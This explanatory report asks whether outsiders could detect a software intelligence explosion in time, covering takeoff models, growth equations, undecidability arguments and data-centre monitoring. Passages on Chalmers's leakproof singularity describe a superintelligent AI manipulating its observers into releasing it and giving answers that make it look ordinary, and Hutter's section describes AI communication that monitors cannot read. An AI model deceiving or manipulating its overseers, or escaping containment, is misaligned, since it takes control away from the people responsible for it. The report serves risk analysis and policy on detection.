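# Could people detect a technological singularity inside computer networks in time to respond?

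## What the question asks

A technological singularity is self-accelerating growth in machine capability after which people can no longer predict or steer events. In the usual account, AI systems do AI research and build successors that are better at it, so progress speeds up with each round. For decades the idea appeared mostly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but it now has a policy literature too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, urge governments in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to start collecting data that could be used to detect the beginning of such a process.

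Whether people could respond in time depends on how long a runaway would take to get out of human reach and how long people would need to notice it, agree on what they were seeing, and act.

### Good's explosion

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

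The argument requires one machine to design a second, the second to design a third, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds this repetition implicit in Good's text and calls the time each round takes the generation time. The argument doesn't specify how long that is, so even if every step is sound, the explosion could take a week or a century.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). It has three steps: there will be AI of at least human level; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He had to assume that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, which some people deny. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are disasters, disinclination and active prevention,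 which would include a timely human response to a warning. He deliberately defined "soon after" loosely, as within decades, to be conservative, though he thought years a reasonable guess for the last step and noted that some people would say days.

### Vinge's singularity and the mathematical one

In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word in a 1983 opinion column and gave it its best-known meaning ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) tied it to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and called that event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

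Vinge expected symptoms before the singularity, as automation took over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas became commonplace ever faster. But the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", who would believe they had only been adjusting some parameters. A month or two later, or perhaps a day or two, the human era would be over. (He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.) So on Vinge's account, people could know for years that a runaway was coming and still miss its start.

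Vinge also wrote of "an exponential runaway", but exponential growth has no singularity in the mathematical sense. A quantity has a singularity when it passes every finite level before some fixed date, so that its graph climbs towards a vertical line. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite on any date.

Ord retells a toy case from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff of how this could happen. Computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on these computers take over the work of doubling it. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so after four years there have been infinitely many doublings. The growth equation that economists apply to AI research can behave the same way.

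Such dates have a poor record as predictions. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population was still finite a month before that date, when Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) described the example in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

Hardly anyone expects growth to become literally infinite. Ord is not sure that any researcher in the field does, and he notes that even Ray Kurzweil, who did more than most to popularise the technological singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely in a finite world. Chan and colleagues give physical reasons why growth must eventually slow. People or machines have to solve some problems one after another, and hardware speed is limited. But the point at which growth slows hardly matters for the question of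 warning. Growth that levelled off at a million times today's capability would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it could still leave people unable to control what happens. A forecast date for infinite growth would not give people a deadline for acting either, since they could lose control well before then.

### Inside cyberspace

The word "cyberspace" dates from Vinge's time; NASA published his paper in a volume about science and engineering "in the Era of Cyberspace". In this report, the word means a change that consists of new software on existing computers that are already networked.

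Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better hardware could contribute to one, but building chip factories and data centres takes years, and people notice the construction. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data, code and ways of organising research, on roughly the same machines. A company could put each improved system back to work on research almost at once.

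A singularity inside computer networks would change files, such as the training code or a model's weights, which are the numbers that store what the model has learned. The data centre would look the same from outside.

Existing hardware could support a great deal of such work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold allowance for error in either direction. The leading companies employ researchers in the thousands. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts at research and cost no more to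 run than today's, so it describes what existing hardware could support if such systems arrived, rather than how that hardware is used now.

Vinge and Chan and colleagues describe different places where the runaway could happen. One of Vinge's four routes was a large computer network that, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence. Nobody in particular owns such a network or keeps its records. Chan and colleagues focus on the data centres of a few companies, where the newest systems go into internal deployment (the company's use of an AI system for its own work, often before any public release). These companies do keep records, but outsiders may not see them.

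### One window and four delays

To ask whether a warning would come in time, one needs a clock with a start and an end.

The window is the time between onset, when progress becomes self-accelerating, and the point of no return, after which no available human action could halt or redirect the process. No agreed measurement of onset exists. Chan and colleagues want companies to report figures that would help to detect it, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce, but they concede in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely remains future work. Building and testing a shutdown procedure adds to the available actions and may move the point of no return later.

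Four things have to happen inside it.

The detection delay is the time from onset until the available data are good enough to distinguish acceleration from steady growth. It exists because the two look much alike at first.

The reporting delay is the time from when something becomes measurable where it happens to when someone who can act on it learns of it. Li and colleagues contrast the ideal observer in their mathematics, who sees every effective new idea and when it arrived, with actual observers, who see manuscripts, experiments, model releases and incomplete records of what anyone has checked.

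Recognition means that the people who must act agree on how to interpret the data, and this also takes time. Li and colleagues give a small example from the month in which they wrote. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal AI model. By the next day it had withdrawn three of them because of a sign error. Anyone measuring progress by counting machine-made ideas would have had to decide what to count and then revise the count.

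The response time runs from the decision to act until the action takes effect. If the action is to halt a computation, the response time ends when the computation stops, not when someone signs the order.

All four delays belong to people watching at ordinary speed, whom the computer scientist Marcus Hutter calls outsiders, as against the insiders, software intelligences that take part in the change. For a timely response the delays must fit inside the window:

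detection delay + reporting delay + recognition + response time < window

This inequality is a way to compare several separate literatures, not a finding from any of them. It also assumes that the four steps happen one after another, which they need not. If officials decided beforehand what a given reading would mean and how they would respond, recognition would take almost no time. Chan and colleagues recommend something similar, with preparations made in advance for governments to activate as the evidence comes in.

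An example shows how much depends on the right-hand side. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing.

| Step | Invented length | Finished, counted from onset |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 4 months | month 4 |
| Reporting delay | 3 months | month 7 |
| Recognition | 2 months | month 9 |
| Response time | 5 months | month 14 |

If onset falls on 1 January and the window is 18 months, the point of no return is 1 July of the following year. The response takes effect on 1 March of that year, four months ahead, so it succeeds. The margin is not comfortable, because if the people in charge argued for seven months instead of two, the response would be a month late.

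If the window is 3 months and every delay stays the same, the point of no return is 1 April, but the data cannot show the acceleration until 1 May. The people in this case do everything as well as those in the first, but they cannot respond in time because detection alone takes longer than the window. Faster reporting or a more decisive government would not change that.

### The pessimist's five premises

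In this report, a pessimist is someone who thinks the warning would come too late, and an optimist is someone who thinks it would come in time. The words refer only to timing, so an optimist may still expect the technology to do great harm. The pessimist's argument has five premises, and the optimist denies each one.

1. The window is short. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and the process passes from onset to the point of no return in months or less. The optimist replies that experiments, long training runs and scarce hardware would hold the pace down, so that the window would last for years.

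2. Acceleration shows in the data only late. By the time anyone can tell the curve from steady growth, most of the window has gone. For the optimist, the growth curve is the wrong thing to watch: other indicators, such as the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, would move earlier, perhaps before onset.

3. The data lie where outsiders cannot see them. AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and they choose what to publish. But employees can see the data, the optimist answers, and reporting duties or auditors inside the companies could bring them out quickly.

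4. People will disagree about what the data mean. Every reading will have an innocent explanation, and some of those who must agree will have reasons to prefer it. The optimist expects either that the evidence would become too plain to dispute or that governments and companies could agree on thresholds beforehand.

5. Action is slow. Laws, treaties and even emergency orders take longer than the window allows. According to the optimist, the action that counts is much smaller than a law or a treaty. It is to stop particular computations in a limited number of data centres, and people could prepare and rehearse that in advance.

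Because the delays add up, the pessimist's argument can succeed even if some of the five premises hold only weakly. Ordinary slowness at any one step would be enough to miss a window of a week, whereas a window of ten years would leave time to respond even if people were slow at every step. Chan and colleagues partly agree with each side. They hold that outsiders currently see too little and that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, but they propose remedies for both problems.

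## What an outside observer could see

Treating detection as a matter of delay assumes that the evidence exists and that people only need time to read it. Two arguments challenge this assumption. Marcus Hutter argued that a runaway would soon become unreadable to the people watching it. A group of computer scientists used a theorem about programs to argue that people might never know a superintelligent machine had arrived. If either argument held without qualification, the detection delay would be infinite and no window would be long enough.

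### Hutter's inward and outward explosions

Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, wrote *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) partly in response to Chalmers. In it, he imagines a society of software intelligences living inside computers and considers how it would look to people who stay outside. An engineer with full access to a company's machines is as much an outsider as a newspaper reader, because both think at human speed.

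Such a society could get more computing power in two ways. In an outward explosion, more and more matter becomes computers of the same efficiency. People could hardly miss that, because the machines would soon compete with them for land, materials and energy. In an inward explosion the amount of matter is fixed, and it becomes better and better computers. From outside, a box stays the same size while more and more happens in it. (A software intelligence explosion goes one step further, since even the computers stay as they are.)

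Hutter thinks people watching the box would gradually lose the ability to follow what happens inside. Once events ran too fast to watch live, they would record them and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow as well, and they could measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties, such as the heat the box gives off.

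Suppose the insiders do in one day what takes outsiders ten days to read. After 30 days, the outsiders have read the first three days of the recording and are 27 days behind. If the insiders speed up, the lag grows faster.

People have already reached this stage with language models, at least judging by how much text the models could generate. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 160,000 tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate 10¹³ tokens a day, which would take some 60 million such readers to get through.

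Outsiders would lag behind only if they tried to read everything. They could stay up to date by reading one page in a thousand, chosen at random. If a single page held the evidence, they would miss it 99.9% of the time, but if 5,000 pages held it, they would have a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. Self-accelerating progress would leave traces on many pages because it changes how fast ordinary work gets done. Even readers who didn't understand the research could see that a training run had reached the same score as an earlier one with half the computation.

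Storage is not a serious limit yet, either. A token takes up about three bytes, so a day's 10¹³ tokens would fit on a couple of large hard disks. Recording every number that a model computes to produce each token would be far harder, and Hutter's point already partly holds there.

He argues that maximally compressed information looks like random noise, a problem that more storage would not solve. A compression program finds regularities in a message and replaces them with something shorter. If the result still has a pattern, the program can use it to shorten the message further, so a fully compressed message has no pattern left. It looks like a series of coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know how to unpack it, so outsiders could not tell perfectly efficient communication between insiders from noise.

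The mathematics is right, but it applies only to the content of messages. Encrypted internet traffic already looks like noise, yet network operators still know how much of it there is, when it travels and between which machines. Real messages also tend to fall short of the limit, because removing the last regularities takes computation and engineers put some redundancy back so that the receiver can correct errors. The receiver also needs a program to unpack each message, and the owner of the machines can look for that program, although it might be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret.

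People can observe some effects of AI systems' communication even if they can't read the messages. Two systems might exchange messages that no person can decode and then order chips, publish a proof or shut down a power station. The pessimist must therefore also assume that the systems do nothing perceptible in the outside world or disguise whatever they do. That seems hard to sustain indefinitely for a process that is supposed to take control away from people. But it might only have to last until the point of no return, after which people would recognise the effects too late to respond.

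Outsiders may be unable to learn the speed from the insiders, because Hutter argues that the insiders would not notice a uniform speed-up. If everything in their world runs twice as fast, including their thoughts and clocks, any comparison they make inside it gives the same result as before. They would see a difference only in the outside world, which would seem slower.

Inside a real data centre, some work would speed up more than other work. Better algorithms might halve the time an experiment takes, but a chip delivery or a reply from a human colleague would take as long as before. An AI system that can read the date could calculate its own rate of progress as easily as a person could. Hutter's thought experiment is still useful for detection because it shows that speed is measured against an outside clock, which people outside have even when they can't follow anything else.

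### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

In Hutter's account, outsiders lose sight of the process because it is fast. Chalmers considered a barrier that people would build deliberately. Because early AI systems might be dangerous, he suggested running them in a simulated world inside a computer, where they could not act directly on ours. People could watch as several generations designed their successors, and decide later whether to let any of them out. In the ideal version, which he called the leakproof singularity, nothing leaves the simulation.

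Chalmers concluded that this ideal is impossible, or at least pointless. To be useful or even interesting to people, the systems must affect them somehow, and people must at least be able to observe the systems. But once anyone does, some information has passed from the simulated world into the real one.

A little information could be enough for a system far more intelligent than people to escape. If it can talk to its observers, it can find out what would persuade them to release it. If it can't talk to them but has read human texts, it could model their psychology and act in ways that lead them to release it. The designers would therefore also have to keep information from getting in, including clues about themselves in the quirks of the simulation. Chalmers thought confinement would almost certainly fail against such a system, though it would be worth having in the early stages.

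He was worried about escape, but the same leak also helps people detect a runaway. A company runs AI systems to get something from them, so it would have no use for a perfectly sealed one. Whatever the company gets out carries some information about what is inside.

If a system only answers yes or no, though, each answer gives observers at most one bit of information, and they would need many answers to establish that it had become twice as good at research. The answers could also be misleading, because a system that could work out what would get it released could also work out which answers would make it look ordinary. And the information goes to whoever is using the terminal, which in a company means its own staff rather than outside observers.

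Chalmers thinks the time to decide might be when the systems begin to design systems as intelligent as they are, which observers of a simulation could watch for. He also suggests that the observers could slow the simulation's clock while they decide. This would give them more time to respond, though it would not speed up detection.

### Can any test recognise superintelligence?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that even unlimited access, including to the program itself, would not guarantee observers an answer.

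They start from Alan Turing's halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever. Turing proved that no single procedure can take any program, together with its input, and always determine correctly which of the two will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would do exactly that:

1. Suppose that a procedure called Harm always determines correctly whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people.
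2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T finishes. So it harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. Anyone who applied Harm to HaltHarm would therefore learn whether T halts. Since T and I could be anything, this would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist.

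To address whether superintelligence can be detected, Alfonseca and colleagues use a more general theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. If a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues count displaying superintelligence as such a property and conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". The Max Planck Society's press statement, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, also includes this claim.

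The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable.

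Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, so predicting the machine would mean predicting all programs. CSER answers that engineers could build a machine that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, and that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no procedure can check every possible AI model, but want the design to provide the guarantee instead, for example by building only systems that always halt after a finite number of steps.

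Researchers also disagree about whether Rice's theorem applies to intelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, builds a formal account of traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a procedure could detect them, so detection may be logically possible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defends the undecidability result for alignment, but notes that this result concerns a machine's behaviour over all inputs. An observer checking whether AI research sped up this month needs to know only what certain machines did with the inputs they received.

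Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate tests, and write that in the best case the error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. Such a test could still be useful, as medical tests are despite their error rates.

The busy beaver, an example used by Alfonseca and colleagues, shows how much people can learn case by case. A busy beaver is a simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols before stopping of any machine with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, mathematicians knew the answer only up to four states, and about 40 irregular machines kept them from settling the five-state case. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it with a computer-checked proof.

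None of this makes a real AI system easy to assess, and CSER warns that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees. It is also easier to confirm that a very capable system has arrived than to confirm that none has. The halting problem has a similar asymmetry. If a program halts, anyone can find out by running it for long enough, but if it never halts, they may wait forever without being sure. Likewise, an AI system that solves a hard research problem in front of witnesses has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the system may have held back or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

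### Chips, electricity and heat

Hardware gives a stronger reason for optimism about detection. Computation needs chips, electricity, cooling and network connections, and outsiders can measure some of these without a company's permission.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: rows of backup generators, a substation, and cooling equipment so large that it spills out around the building or onto the roof. The cooling is especially informative because the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans and estimate from product specifications how much heat each unit removes. Then they calculate:

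power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document states how much water the towers can handle, which converts to almost exactly the same figure. Thermal images from drones can help show whether a site is running.

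By Epoch AI's own analysis, about 80% of its estimates of computing power supply fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but some sites are harder to assess. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. A standard Amazon building can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI's search misses many sites below 100 megawatts. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

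Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares official milestones with images of two sites, the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that such images reveal little about the number, type or power consumption of chips. FAS concedes that satellites cannot photograph chips indoors, but argues that the images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

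Sales figures fill part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published in January 2026, adds that this hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes.

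These are estimates too. Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip, so the analysts have to divide each quarter's revenue among the types, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* table gives about 148,000 units of the A100, an older Nvidia chip, for the first quarter of 2022, with a range from 113,000 to 191,000. Quarterly accounts also come out only after the quarter ends, which is a long delay if the window is three months.

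A hardware-driven explosion would show up in most of this, because someone would have to make the extra chips, house them and supply them with power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the fastest of the largest projects go from empty land to operation in under two years, which would still give people time to notice the construction.

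New chips in an existing building are harder to notice. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* profile projects that by the third quarter of 2028, the whole Omaha site's computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100 equivalents, while the power of its computing equipment will grow only 1.7-fold, from 237 to 395 megawatts. An observer who tracked only electricity would miss most of the growth in computing capacity, though chip sales might reveal it.

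In a software explosion on fixed hardware, the same measurements would barely change.

| What outsiders could measure | Hardware-driven explosion | Software explosion on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Rise steeply | No change |
| New buildings and substations | Multiply, often a year or more before use | No change |
| Cooling equipment | Increases, or operators replace it | No change |
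| Electricity use | Rises, though more slowly than computing capacity | Little change if the chips are already busy |
| Network capacity | Grows as companies connect more machines | No change, though the traffic may shift |

In the software case, electricity use could rise somewhat if a company put idle chips to work on research, but only up to the site's limit. The company could also divert chips from serving customers. For example, a hypothetical company with the equivalent of a million H100s could triple the computing power behind its research, without buying more chips, by raising the share it uses for research from 30% to 90%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but it combines research, training and running models for users, so its total would stay the same. Customers might notice slower service or higher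 prices, but these have many ordinary causes.

Ordinary growth would help hide any small physical trace. Epoch AI figures summarised in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) imply that the world's AI hardware grows by about 35% in a typical three months. An estimate for a single site can easily be wrong by that much. If a software explosion led companies to switch on a few more machines, nobody would notice the increase in these data.

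An outsider could use physical measurements to estimate an upper limit on the computing power available at the start of a software explosion. Chan and colleagues calculated their figure of about 20 million AI workers starting from an estimate of a company's computing power, and an outsider who knew the chips at a site could make the same calculation for that site. The outsider would often not know whose programs run there, because developers rent much of their computing power under secret arrangements. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user with the note "speculative". An outsider would need to see the company's records to learn whether AI systems there had begun to speed up their own development.

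## How long the window would be

Estimates of the window range from minutes to decades. Older estimates are based mostly on analogies, while newer ones come from an equation that economists use to model research in general. The equation doesn't give a definite length for the window, but it shows which assumptions shorten it.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom modeled the speed of improvement as the skilled effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely because, once an AI system supplied most of the effort, each improvement would add to the effort behind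 the next. He warned that in a fast takeoff, people might notice nothing unusual until they had already lost.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes one of Bostrom's models to show how much growth it assumes. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Anyone who waited for the thousandfold increase before acting would have about three days left.

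Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for the fast end of the range. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same plan, yet people have been to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently bring a huge change in ability. He argued that an AI system that could rewrite its own program would make such changes far faster than evolution did, and that each gain would help it find the next. He thought a huge rise in ability could take weeks or even hours.

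Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that is very good at improving AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and competing companies will put it to use at once. Economic growth would therefore speed up well before any system could rapidly improve itself on its own. Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his gradual takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. But it would give people years of warning, while the takeoff Yudkowsky described might give them none.

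Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider Bostrom's fast takeoff very unlikely now, because computing power is limited and training a new leading model takes about three months. In the model they cite, a takeoff lasts months even with very aggressive assumptions. They add that recent language models are arguably human-level by the standards of the older debate, and no superintelligence followed within days. AI systems have also taken over AI research task by task, much as Christiano expected. That doesn't show how quickly they will take over the remaining tasks, or what will happen once none remain.

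### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues model the period after AI systems have taken over all of AI research. They start from a standard equation for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. It covers both efficiency (doing the same tasks with less computing power) and capability (doing tasks that earlier systems could not do).
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises.
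- E is effective research labour, the amount of research work that people or AI systems do.
- λ (lambda) measures what extra labour adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they get in each other's way or duplicate work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a workforce of constant size keeps up the same percentage growth for ever. The higher β is, the faster that growth fades.

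Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If better software lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, a doubling of A doubles E. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is the constant k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ − β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, even with an enormous automated workforce.

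Chan and colleagues express this condition as the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. If r is above 1, automated research accelerates itself. If r is exactly 1, the growing workforce and the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancel out, and progress continues at a steady percentage rate.

The step E = kA is the weakest part of the derivation. It works well for efficiency, because a company can count how many copies of a system its computers can run. For capability, the model treats a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, in which case capability gains would add more research labour than the equation allows.

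### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues average estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for the equation. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. Nine doublings take:

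4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. AI systems would make as much progress in about five weeks as is made in a year at today's pace.

If the doublings continued forever, their lengths would add up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 18.75 months. The model breaks down at that point because software quality would be infinite. The table is calculated from the figures above and shows how the time before that limit runs out.

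| Doublings completed | Software quality, compared with the start | Months since the start | Length of the next doubling, in months | Months left before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 512 | 17.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In every row, the time left is a little over four times the length of the next doubling, so someone who believed the model could estimate the remaining time from the current pace alone. The first three doublings, which look least dramatic, take up more than half of the 18.75 months.

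The window starts when AI research is fully automated, which no company has achieved. Chan and colleagues write that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still below the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. An explosion could also begin before full automation, if AI systems doing most of the work were enough to make progress self-accelerating. Davidson and colleagues think the transition from human-driven to AI-driven research could take anywhere from months to decades. A slow transition could make the window much longer than in the example.

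The limit at 18.75 months marks where the model fails. It is neither a forecast nor the point of no return.

Within the model, though, the exact position of the point of no return has surprisingly little effect on how long people have to respond. If they lose control when software quality reaches 64 times its starting level, they have about 15 months. If they can safely handle eight times that quality, and lose control only at 512 times the starting level, they have about 17 months.

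Real progress would be less regular. Li and colleagues keep the same values of λ and β but replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more and more often as capability grows. If each improvement doubles software quality, the average time to the limit is 19.0 months (not 18.75, because they don't round to 76%). The limit comes before 9.7 months in 5% of cases and after 31.9 months in another 5%. With many improvements of 1% each, the middle 90% of cases fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. With rare tenfold leaps, they fall between 6.9 and 57 months.

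In the version with doublings, the limit arrives within a year of full automation in 14% of cases, so a response that took twelve months would be too late that often even if people started on the day of full automation. Li and colleagues calculate that to reduce this risk to 5%, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still 5.6 months. In this example, that means starting before full automation, because the expected doubling time at full automation is 4.5 months.

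### Generation time

Growth can be faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord argues that this is the more realistic kind of intelligence explosion, and that equations like the one above make infinite growth look easier than it is.

In that equation, the speed of progress is proportional to A^(1 + ε), where ε (epsilon) is λ − β. If ε is even slightly above zero, A becomes infinite at a finite date because, as in Solomonoff's toy case, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took.

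Ord also considers what happens if A grows at a speed proportional to A × log(A). Growth still accelerates without end, but the doubling times shrink more slowly, roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The sum of these times has no limit, so A eventually reaches every finite level but never becomes infinite. This could happen if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. On its own it would be a narrow special case, and Ord says he would treat it as an interesting footnote if he had not also looked at how the feedback loop works in practice.

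The growth equation assumes that each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next, but a company works in rounds. It trains a system, uses it for research, and uses the results to train a successor. The length of a round, called the generation time, differs from the doubling time. If a round takes three months and multiplies software quality by eight, the generation time is three months and the doubling time is one month.

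If every round takes at least a week, there can be at most 52 rounds in a year. Each round starts from a finite level and adds a finite amount, so the level is still finite after 52 rounds, however large the gains are. The level can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit before it, which requires the time per round to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time is finite.

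Ord proves that growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without bound. The size of the gains hardly matters. Adding the same small amount in every round is sufficient if generation times shrink this fast, but even enormous multiplication in each round won't produce an asymptote if they don't.

He thinks it highly unlikely that people or machines could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds can already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the surrounding program that decides when to call the model and with which tools. But that is a small part of AI research, and repeatedly rewriting the program without changing the model would soon stop helping. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to show benefits, and a successor to today's chip-printing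 machines could take decades.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. Growth is faster than exponential while AI systems take over research and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth might settle into a steady but very fast exponential, then level off as the systems approach some limit on intelligence or efficiency. Because so much depends on how long each round takes, he suggests that governments might require leading companies to report this.

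A comparison with Chan and colleagues' example shows that the limit on generation time would start to matter at the second large jump in ability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, has recently produced a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. On the 76% rule, software alone would produce the first such jump in 17.5 months, the second in about five weeks and the third in about two days. Training runs that last three months are compatible with the first jump but not with the second or third, unless a single round could produce a whole jump or rounds became much shorter.

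Li and colleagues reach a matching result by adding a delay to the growth equation. In their version, an improvement joins the research effort only after a fixed time D, which stands for training and deployment:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1 − β) × (k × A(t − D))^λ

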